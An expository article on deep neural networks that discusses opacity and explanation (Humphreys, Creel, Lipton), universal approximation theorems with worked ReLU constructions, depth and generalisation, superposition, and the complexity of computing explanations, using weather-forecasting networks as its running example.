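# Approximation power and explanatory power in deep neural networks, and the debate over transparency

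## What does it mean to say that a neural network predicts but does not explain?

A deep neural network is a computer model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its designers choose the layout, but an algorithm sets the rule that turns inputs into outputs, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs match a large collection of examples. Such networks recognise images, translate text and predict the shapes of proteins, and in several fields they have outperformed models that experts built from theory. Scientists and philosophers still often call them black boxes, complaining that their answers are accurate but do not improve anyone's understanding.

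Weather forecasting is a clear example. Conventional forecasting programs use approximations of physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Weyn, Durran and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, trained neural networks without these laws, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The networks took in six quantities, including the temperature two metres above the ground, at two times six hours apart, and predicted the same quantities for six and twelve hours later. The only other inputs were incoming sunlight, the height of the terrain and a map of land and sea. The researchers extended the forecast to six weeks by feeding each output back in as the next input. Over land, their forecasts scored only modestly below those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather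 Forecasts (ECMWF) at four to six weeks, though ECMWF's were better at shorter range. The philosopher Claus Beisbart opens *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) with this case and remarks that building the networks used "almost no scientific knowledge about the weather".

Forecasting networks have since improved a good deal. In July 2025, ECMWF put an ensemble of network forecasts into daily operation alongside its physics-based system. It reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025). On the six-week task, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental network that matches the physics-based ensemble's skill from week two to week six.

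The phrase "almost no scientific knowledge" needs qualifying. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) points out that these networks mostly depend on ERA5 and on ECMWF's estimates of the current weather, both of which a physics-based model helps to produce. Meteorology therefore enters through the data even where nobody has written it into the network. According to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, ECMWF also imposes a few physical limits on the outputs, such as preventing negative values for quantities that cannot be negative. In *From observations to forecasts* (2026), ECMWF presented a prototype that goes further than Weyn and colleagues did, because its developers trained it only on observations from sources such as satellites, ground stations, ships and aircraft.

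### Units, weights, layers and training

A network small enough to work through by hand has the same parts as a large one. Suppose it has to forecast how many degrees above the seasonal normal tomorrow's temperature will be, given that today's is 4 degrees above and yesterday's was 2 degrees above.

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the products, usually together with a constant (zero here, for simplicity). It then passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and in a deep network each layer's outputs serve as inputs to the next. Let the small network have one layer of two units, A and B, and a final unit that combines them without any cut-off at zero:

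A = max(0, 1.0 × 4 − 0.5 × 2) = 3

B = max(0, −1.0 × 4 + 1.0 × 2) = 0

forecast = 0.8 × A + 0.5 × B = 2.4

The next day is 3.4 degrees above normal, so the forecast was 1.0 degree too low. The squared error, a common measure of how bad a forecast is, is also 1.0.

Training changes the weights to reduce this error. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how fast the squared error would change if only that weight changed slightly. Raising the final unit's weight on A would lower the error at a rate of 2 × 1.0 × 3 = 6. The rate is 2 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 for A's weight on today's temperature and 3.2 for its weight on yesterday's. The weights into and out of B have a rate of zero because B was inactive on this example. The algorithm then moves each weight by a small fraction of its rate, in the direction that lowers the error. If that fraction is one hundredth, the final unit's weight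 on A rises from 0.8 to 0.86, A's weight on today's temperature from 1.0 to 1.064, and its weight on yesterday's from −0.5 to −0.468. The same inputs now yield a forecast of about 2.86, and the squared error drops from 1.0 to about 0.30.

This procedure is gradient descent. In large networks, back-propagation computes all the rates in one sweep from the output back to the inputs, and gradient descent repeats the step over many examples to reduce the average error. Weyn and colleagues trained their networks this way. Each network had 2,676,376 weights and took six to eight days to train. The procedure uses only the examples and the size of the error, with no reference to fronts, winds or radiation.

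### Two things to explain

The phrase "black box" conflates the question of how the small network arrived at 2.4 with the question of why tomorrow will be warm. Answering the first explains the model, by giving the steps that turn inputs into outputs or the reasons those steps yield one output and not another, while answering the second explains the phenomenon. Beisbart surveys the main philosophical theories of explanation and finds that, to explain a phenomenon, nearly all of them require an argument that leads to a statement about it, leaves out irrelevant information and meets some further condition, such as containing a law of nature or describing a cause or mechanism.

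A person can fully explain how a model works without explaining the phenomenon it predicts. For the day in the example, the small network before its training step reduces to one formula, 0.8 times today's figure minus 0.4 times yesterday's. The formula shows exactly how the network reaches its prediction, but not why the air is warm. Kathleen Creel discusses a real case from political science in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. In 1978 Ray Fair published a model of elections in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and returns the governing party to power. Later writers accepted the correlation as fairly robust but refused to count it as a satisfying theory until someone had explained the processes behind it. Creel concludes that the model "remains opaque", although the model itself is easy to follow and only an account of the voters is missing.

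A readable pattern can also be misleading. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, but because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

It is just as common to understand a phenomenon without understanding how a network predicts it. Meteorologists can explain why afternoons are warmer than nights. Sunlight heats the ground, which heats the lowest layer of air, and both cool after sunset. Weyn and colleagues found that their networks forecast this daily cycle very well without any explicit formula for the exchange of heat in that layer. The meteorologists' explanation holds whether or not anyone can find it in the networks' weights,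 but it doesn't show how 2.7 million weights reproduce the cycle.

### Opacity and transparency

Most philosophical discussion of the model side starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations, not specifically for neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if some epistemically relevant element of the process is unknown to X at t. What counts as relevant varies with the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another would skip as trivial. Opacity also depends on who is looking and when, so a network can be more opaque to a patient than to the engineer who trained it, and it can become less opaque as people study it. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, in which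 X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

A neural network can do far too many calculations for a person to work through by hand. The first layer of a network like that of Weyn and colleagues covers 24,576 grid cells and performs 9,216 multiplications for each, about 226 million in all. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about seven years to complete that layer. Ten more layers of weights follow, and one complete pass moves the forecast ahead by twelve hours.

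Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys opacity to today's language models because neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time. Creel had already objected to tying opacity to speed, since even a trivial sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch but can be checked afterwards. Size explains opacity better, because checking a long enough program line by line would take more than a lifetime. But on Creel's account, even someone with unlimited time who followed every step might still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

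Creel therefore splits transparency by level of description. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how code realises that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including its hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Physics-based climate models, for example, often lack functional transparency because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that work but have no principled justification. Without structural transparency, errors can go unnoticed for years. Cosmologists discovered coding mistakes only when they compared the results of two standard software packages they had been relying on. A run can also go wrong when the program is faultless, as when cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne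 telescope and corrupt its data.

ECMWF ran into a problem at this last level when it revised the physics-based system that supplies its network with starting conditions. Clare and colleagues report that errors in two-metre temperature rose by up to 20% when the older network started from the new estimates. The network itself had not changed, so finding the cause required knowing what had gone into it.

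Trained networks mainly lack functional transparency. Creel notes that people wrote and understand the algorithm that guides the learning, but nobody wrote the algorithm that results from it. A person with a smaller network's weights and input could trace every unit's response and work out the output, yet still not know why the network classifies images correctly. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, holds that trained networks also lack structural transparency, since it is unclear how the weights realise the learned algorithm.

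Lipton, a computer scientist, makes different distinctions, and much of the technical literature uses his terms. For Lipton, transparency concerns how a model works, and it comes in several kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, such as whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. The three-unit network above is simulatable. Lipton denies that simple kinds of model are transparent by nature, because a linear formula with thousands of terms may be harder to understand than a compact network. Even clearly labelled weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the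 model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Creel considers simulatability too weak a test of transparency if it means only that a person can follow one calculation. A program might have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else.

Lipton contrasts transparency with *post hoc* explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model, often without showing how the model works. For example, a diagnostic system might support its diagnosis of a tumour by showing similar past cases, or a second program might explain the output in words. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

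Companies keep some models secret, which matters for the people those models judge, but publishing a model does not remove the opacity that Humphreys and Creel describe. Anyone can download the weights of the forecasting network that ECMWF has run since May 2026, a 2.55-gigabyte file released under an open licence, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) sets out the network's inputs and most of its training data. Duede calls deep networks "fully transparent" in a purely mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection, but insists that their logic remains largely unintelligible. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) makes a similar point about prediction, arguing that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so researchers are limited by how far they can make sense of it.

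### The claim about explanatory content

Sceptics about what networks offer science usually doubt that they help us understand the phenomenon being predicted. Beisbart quotes Artem Kaznatcheev, who wrote in 2013 that "it really is easier to predict than to understand" and warned that blind statistics on big data brings quick practical results at the expense of the understanding science needs in the long run. In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) similarly writes that current weather networks are "not learning physics that they then apply" but correlations, which they carry forward as if these would persist. Schmidt gives the example of a network trained on past weather, where the next few hours mostly resemble the last few. If someone suddenly raises the ocean temperature in the input, a physics-based model warms the air, whereas the network tends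 to keep the air as it was. Schmidt adds that such networks, used as climate models, provide no understanding of why things change.

The claim is that deep neural networks lack explanatory content. Training gives a network weights that determine which output goes with which input, but nothing in those weights amounts to a law, cause or mechanism of what it predicts. Opacity alone would not establish this, because a network might embody a law that nobody has yet found. Beisbart's own, more guarded position is that scientists typically do not know whether a network contains an explanation, and so cannot use one.

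## How can a neural network approximate almost any function?

Gradient descent requires no knowledge of the subject, so engineers can use it on weather, images and text. This works partly because neural networks can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Mathematicians proved this in the late 1980s with the universal approximation theorems.

### The theorem

The classic theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between the inputs and the output. Such a network computes

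G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs and N is the number of hidden units. For each unit, w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, b is the constant, and σ is the unit's fixed function, called the activation function. The output weights a combine the results.

The proof in Cybenko (1989), *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, applies to any continuous σ that approaches 0 for very negative sums and 1 for very large ones. Let f be any continuous function on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive number, however small. Cybenko proved that for some finite N and some choice of weights and constants, |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. The theorem sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

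A network that sorts images into classes has to approximate a function that jumps from one class to another. A network of continuous units can't reproduce a jump exactly, but Cybenko showed that it can be as accurate as desired everywhere except on a part of the input cube whose volume is as small as desired. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, reached a similarly general conclusion for any "squashing" activation function and all Borel measurable target functions, which include practically every function that arises in applications.

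Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild conditions on the activation function σ, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on every bounded region if and only if σ is not a polynomial. If σ squares its input, for example, every unit produces a quadratic function, and a sum of quadratics is still quadratic however many units there are, so the network cannot follow a curve that turns three times. The constants b matter too. If σ is the sine function and there are no constants, every output satisfies G(−x) = −G(x), so the network cannot approximate the cosine well.

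The theorem of Leshno and colleagues covers the cut-off at zero used in the small forecasting network above. This activation function is usually called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and is written here as R(z) = max(0, z).

### Building a function from bumps

Cybenko's proof is indirect. It assumes that networks miss some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't produce any weights. For ReLU units and a single input, there is a direct construction. Three units make a tent-shaped bump of height 1, centred at c and reaching a distance h to either side:

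tent(x) = [R(x − c + h) − 2R(x − c) + R(x − c − h)] / h

The first unit makes the output rise steadily from c − h. The second has twice the weight and a minus sign, so the output falls equally steeply from c. The third cancels the fall at c + h, and the output then stays at zero.

We can approximate f on an interval by placing a tent function at each of a set of grid points spaced h apart, multiplying each tent by the value of f at its centre, and adding them up. The sum equals f at every grid point and is a straight line between neighbouring points. Because f is continuous, a fine enough grid brings the sum within ε of f everywhere on the interval.

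With several inputs, a second hidden layer makes this easy. For two inputs, build a flat-topped bump in each, add the two, subtract 1 and apply R. The result is positive only where both bumps are, which confines it to one small square. Giving each square's bump the value of f in that square yields a rough copy of f. (One hidden layer is still enough in principle. Leshno and colleagues first approximate f by a sum of functions that each vary in only one direction, then build those from units.)

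The number of units such a grid needs grows rapidly with the number of inputs. In *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) put it on the order of (1/δ)^d for a two-layer construction of this kind, where δ is the side of a cell and d is the number of inputs. With cells one tenth wide, two inputs require 100 cells and ten inputs require ten billion. Cybenko suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

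### A worked example: squaring a number

ReLU networks produce only straight pieces, so even the curve x² takes some work. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, found an economical way to approximate it for x between 0 and 1. The construction uses a single tent that spans the whole interval:

g(x) = 2R(x) − 4R(x − ½) + 2R(x − 1)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output back into it gives g₂(x) = g(g(x)), which has two teeth because the inner function covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so s applications give a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth of height 1.

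The approximation starts with the straight line x, which agrees with x² at 0 and at 1 but is too high in between. The gap is widest in the middle, where it is ½ − ¼ = ¼. Subtracting g(x)/4 removes the gap there and leaves two straight pieces that agree with x² at 0, ½ and 1. Both are still too high in their middles, by 1/16 in each case. The two gaps are equal because x² curves by the same amount everywhere. Subtracting g₂(x)/16, which has one tooth over each half, corrects both at once. After m rounds the approximation is

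f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − g_m(x)/4^m

where g₁ is g itself. It agrees with x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points, and its error anywhere on the interval is at most 2^(−2m−2). The table follows the calculation for x = 0.3, whose square is 0.09.

| Round s | g_s(0.3) | Amount subtracted | Estimate of 0.3² | Largest error anywhere on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0625 |
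| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.00625 | 0.09375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.003125 | 0.090625 | 0.00098 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.00039 | 0.09023 | 0.00024 |

Each round takes one more hidden layer. The layout in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) needs at most five units per layer, so 25 hidden units are enough for five rounds.

Squaring also gives multiplication, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). Yarotsky combines approximate products into polynomials and uses these to approximate general smooth functions patch by patch. For functions of d inputs with n well-behaved derivatives, the network size needed for error ε grows roughly as ε^(−d/n). With ten inputs, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many units if the function has one such derivative, but only about twice as many if it has ten.

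### What depth adds

The squaring network is small because each layer works on the output of the one before. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a general theorem based on this observation. Stacking layers can multiply the number of bends in the function a network computes, while placing more units side by side only adds to that number.

Applying g twenty times produces a sawtooth with 2^20 straight pieces, just over a million. A deep network can compute it with twenty layers of three units each. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so an exact copy needs more than a million units. The gain from depth is smaller for a gentle curve such as x². Nine layers of five units each can keep the error below one millionth, whereas a single hidden layer needs more than 350 units.

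Telgarsky's theorem rules out good approximations as well as exact copies. The proof uses the number of stretches of a line on which a network's output stays on one side of ½. For a ReLU network with m units in l layers, that number is at most 2(2m/l)^l. This bound grows exponentially with the number of layers if the units per layer are fixed, but only polynomially with the number of units if the layers are fixed. It follows that for every whole number k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can exactly compute some function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a twenty-layer network can't match it to that accuracy even with a million units.

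The theorem supplies one such function for each k, but these functions zigzag so sharply that few applications would need them. A more realistic argument for depth comes from functions built up in stages. Suppose a function of eight inputs first combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and finally combines the last two. It is made of seven functions of two inputs each. By the rough count of cells used earlier, seven grids of 100 cells replace one grid of 100 million, ignoring how errors build up between stages. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that deep networks need far fewer parameters than shallow ones for functions with this kind of structure. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that vision, language and speech have this structure, which is a plausible intuition but has not been proved.

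### When many inputs do no harm

Some functions of many inputs are cheap to approximate even with one hidden layer. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a large class of them by writing a function as a combination of waves. Multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency and add up the products. The total, C, is large for functions with a lot of rapid variation. In the form that Mukherjee and Talukdar give, a network with about m sigmoidal units can approximate the function on a ball of radius r with an average squared error of at most

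4r²C² / m

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. If r = 1 and C = 5, about 10,000 units reduce the average squared error to 0.01, whether the function has three inputs or three thousand. Barron contrasts this with series whose terms are the same for every target function. A network does better because the weights inside its units can adapt to the target, whereas a grid must cover the whole region with cells.

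Barron's bound can still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C. For the function cos x₁ + cos x₂ + … + cos x_d, each input adds 1 to C, so the bound on the error grows with the square of d. This is much slower than the exponential growth of a grid. But for functions whose C grows exponentially with d, the bound grows exponentially too.

### From existence to learning

Cybenko wrote that his paper had "focused only on existence", and Leshno and colleagues stated that theirs did not concern learning. A proof that good weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them. If a first-layer unit is inactive on every example, as unit B was on the one example in the small forecasting network, training never changes it, even if different weights would make it useful. In practice, large networks train well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory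 of Deep Learning* that they train better than classical theory can guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the target function is known everywhere, while a learner sees only a finite number of examples. The sawtooth with twenty applications of g has more than half a million teeth, so a thousand examples would fall on at most a thousand of them and would look like random scatter. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) takes the limited data into account. Adding units reduces the approximation error but also adds weights that must be estimated from the data. With N examples, d inputs and the best number of units, Barron's bound on the average squared error is of the order of C√((d/N) log N). If we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many examples, and a function with twice as many inputs but the same C requires twice as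 many. These are modest data requirements, but the bound applies to a well-chosen fit and does not show that gradient descent will produce one.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region. Yarotsky's network is accurate to within 0.00024 on the interval from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the tent function gives 2 × 2 − 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 0. All the later sawtooths are then zero too, so the network subtracts nothing from x and returns 2 instead of the correct square, 4. At x = 10 it returns 10 instead of 100. Extra rounds improve the fit inside the interval but don't change these outputs. Another network could cover the interval from 0 to 10, but someone would have to choose that range in advance, and the network would fail in the same way beyond 10.

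*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) adds that the theorem assumes a fixed target, while many natural systems keep changing. A network that perfectly fits the past relation between inputs and outputs can fit a later one poorly. This limits what we can infer from the theorem, but it does not show that networks fail on changing systems, since engineers can retrain them or give them inputs that track the change.

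### Random labels and the puzzle of generalisation

In Barron's analysis, the best number of units grows only with the square root of the number of examples, but modern networks often have far more weights than examples. According to classical learning theory, this should be risky, because a model flexible enough to fit anything may fit the accidents of its training data and then generalise poorly, meaning that it does badly on new cases.

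*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, tested this flexibility directly. The researchers took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard image networks with the same settings as before. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong on 90% of new images, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. They also fitted images whose pixels the researchers had scrambled or replaced with noise, and did so faster than they fitted the random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their error rate on new images approached 90% as the share of random labels rose.

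The same kinds of network generalise well when trained on the true labels. The experiment rules out the explanation that, despite their size, they can effectively represent only simple relations. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, networks with that limitation would have failed on the random training labels, but these networks fitted them. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits during training, does not explain the result either. The networks generalised without it, and in most cases they still fitted random labels closely when it was switched on.

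Researchers have therefore shifted their attention from what networks can represent to which of the many possible fits training selects. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Gradient descent can have such a bias without any added rule, even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to the inputs, so w₂ is always twice w₁ and training ends at (1, 2). Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights.

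Nobody has a comparably complete account of deep networks, but Simon and colleagues point to partial ones. In some simplified settings, such as networks without activation functions, mathematics fully describes how networks learn. Other work studies networks in the limit of infinite width, and simple empirical laws predict how performance improves with scale. Simon and colleagues expect this work to grow into a theory of training comparable to mechanics in physics, but they acknowledge that no unified framework yet explains why networks perform as well as they do. Any such explanation has to include the data as well as the training method, since the networks of Zhang and colleagues generalised only when the labels followed the content of the images.

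### Polynomials and lookup tables are universal too

Networks share universal approximation with much older tools. Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed interval, and Leshno and colleagues use that theorem in their proof. The theorem is consistent with their finding that a single layer of units with a polynomial activation function is not a universal approximator. Weierstrass's result relies on polynomials of any degree, whereas a layer with one fixed polynomial activation function can only produce polynomials up to that function's degree.

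A lookup table is also universal. It divides the region into small cells and stores one value of the function for each. For x² between 0 and 1, a step-by-step recipe in Mukherjee and Talukdar's survey uses 8,192 entries to match the accuracy of Yarotsky's 25 units. A polynomial represents x² exactly with one term. How efficient a universal family is depends on the function.

Universality therefore can't explain why networks succeed where tables fail. A CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. A table that divided the range of each number into ten intervals would have 10^3072 cells, and it would have no output for almost all of them because they would contain no training example. A network trained on the same photographs gives useful outputs for new ones because of how it generalizes from the examples, which the approximation theorem does not describe.

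A model can belong to a universal family and still be transparent. Anyone can check an entry in a short table or follow a polynomial with a few terms. Yarotsky's squaring network has several layers, but it is readable too, because a mathematician chose every weight for a purpose explained in the proof.

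## Why are the workings of a trained network hard to read?

Gradient descent sets a network's weights, and nothing in that procedure favours weights that a person can follow. Most of what makes the trained network hard to read also helps it perform well, so a more readable design may perform worse.

### Training rewards accuracy alone

The error that training reduces depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same error, even if the units of one match familiar concepts and the units of the other don't.

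Some units match a concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, that respond to curves. They suggest that the activation function encourages such matches because it acts on each unit separately. Clean matches seem rare in large language models, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*.

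Networks are useful partly because they aren't limited to human concepts. Nobody can write down a formula that uses a photograph's pixels to tell dogs from cats, and Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because of this kind of difficulty. Elhage and colleagues likewise choose not to define a network's features as concepts people already have. A network that predicts protein shapes might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist recognises at first.

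### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. If we treat the activities of a layer's units as coordinates in a space, a feature often corresponds to a direction in that space. Two units provide only two directions at right angles, but a network can store more than two features in them by using directions that aren't all at right angles, which is called superposition.

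*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours and two units. Each colour has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a colour is found by multiplying the activities of the two units by the coordinates of that colour's direction and adding the products. A ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

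| Colours present | Activities of the two units | Readings for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the ReLU removes the interference. With two at equal strength, the output contains the right colours at half their strength. With all three at equal strength, the directions cancel and the result looks the same as no colour at all. The first unit's activity is 1 for red and −0.5 for either green or blue, so anyone who studied that unit alone would find a puzzling mixture of responses.

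Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Suppose a network has one unit for two features. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present its strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the network stores only one feature and always outputs zero for the other, its average squared error is p/3. If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the average falls to p²/3. For features present 1% of the time, superposition reduces the error a hundredfold.

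Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five as directions forming a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU at the output never stored more features than they had units.

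Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied features that are either on or off, in a layer with d units and n features whose directions are well spread out. They proved that if features switch on at random, a ReLU reading very probably identifies exactly which ones are on, as long as their expected number is at most of the order of d/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination needs a stricter limit, of the order of √d for the best-spread directions. Ignoring constant factors, a layer of 10,000 units with a million features could handle about 700 active features at once in the random case and 100 in the worst case.

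Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. Some evidence suggests that part of it does. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a study of word representations in which the entry for "tie" combined directions related to clothing and to competition records. They also note that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

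*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares a network in superposition to a compressed version of a larger one in which each unit represents a single concept. The larger network would be easier to read but need far more units. Some researchers try to recover the larger network's features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that separate overlapping directions.

### Many sets of weights for one function

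Reordering the units in a layer does not change a network's output, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them.

ReLU units also allow weights to be rescaled without changing the network's output. In the small forecasting network, doubling unit A's incoming weights from 1.0 and −0.5 to 2.0 and −1.0 raises its activity from 3 to 6. Halving its outgoing weight from 0.8 to 0.4 brings the forecast back to 2.4. Elhage and colleagues describe a wider range of such changes for the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Any reversible mixing of these numbers leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if the next layer's weights undo it.

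The size of a single weight therefore means little by itself. Unlike superposition, these symmetries add nothing to what a network can compute, and they are a milder obstacle. Researchers can fix a standard order and scale for the units, or study directions instead of individual entries. (Networks that compute different functions but predict equally well raise a separate problem.)

Symmetries can even make training easier to analyse. Simon and colleagues explain that a continuous symmetry, meaning one that can be applied by any amount, implies a quantity that stays constant when gradient descent takes very small steps. Rescaling a ReLU unit is a continuous symmetry, unlike reordering units, and its constant quantity is the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the squared outgoing weight. In the training step worked through earlier, this quantity went from 0.610 to 0.612 for unit A, although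 all three weights changed.

### Size and interaction

Even a reader who knows every weight still has to work out how the units combine. On the day in the forecasting example, only unit A was active, so the small network's formula was 0.8 times today's figure minus 0.4 times yesterday's. If today's figure is 3 and yesterday's was 4, both units are active, and the same weights give 0.3 times today's figure plus 0.1 times yesterday's. A higher temperature yesterday would lower the first forecast but raise the second, so the effect of yesterday's temperature depends on today's.

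Two units can be on or off in four combinations, each with its own formula. With enough inputs, each additional unit can double the number of combinations, so fifty units allow about a million billion. This variety lets a network follow a curve. Without activation functions, any stack of layers reduces to a single linear formula.

Larger networks also tend to be more accurate. Simon and colleagues describe how, within one family of designs, error on new data falls as a power law in network size and in the amounts of data and computing. This means each tenfold increase reduces the error by roughly the same factor. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to build networks that are too large to read step by step.

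### How hard it is to compute an explanation

A computer might explain a network's decisions instead of a person. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation this would take for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. It considers three ways to explain a single decision. A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. A *minimum change* is the smallest set of inputs that, if flipped, would reverse the decision. *Counting completions* means fixing some of the inputs and counting how many settings of the others lead to a yes.

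Smallest sufficient reasons and minimum changes are easy to find for a linear model. Suppose a lender approves an application when 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 5, where each letter is 0 or 1. An applicant with a, b and d equal to 1 and c equal to 0 scores 8. Flipping a lowers the score to 4 and reverses the decision, so the minimum change is one input. Fixing a and b at 1 guarantees a score of at least 7, while no single input guarantees 5, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs. Ranking the inputs by their contribution always finds both answers. A network has no fixed ranking, because the contribution of one input depends on the others.

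Barceló and colleagues compared linear models and multilayer ReLU networks with decision diagrams, which test one input at a time and branch on the result. Decision trees are one kind of decision diagram.

| Task | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
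| Find a smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. Counting completions takes polynomial time for decision diagrams, but for linear models it is in the same class of hard problems as for networks.

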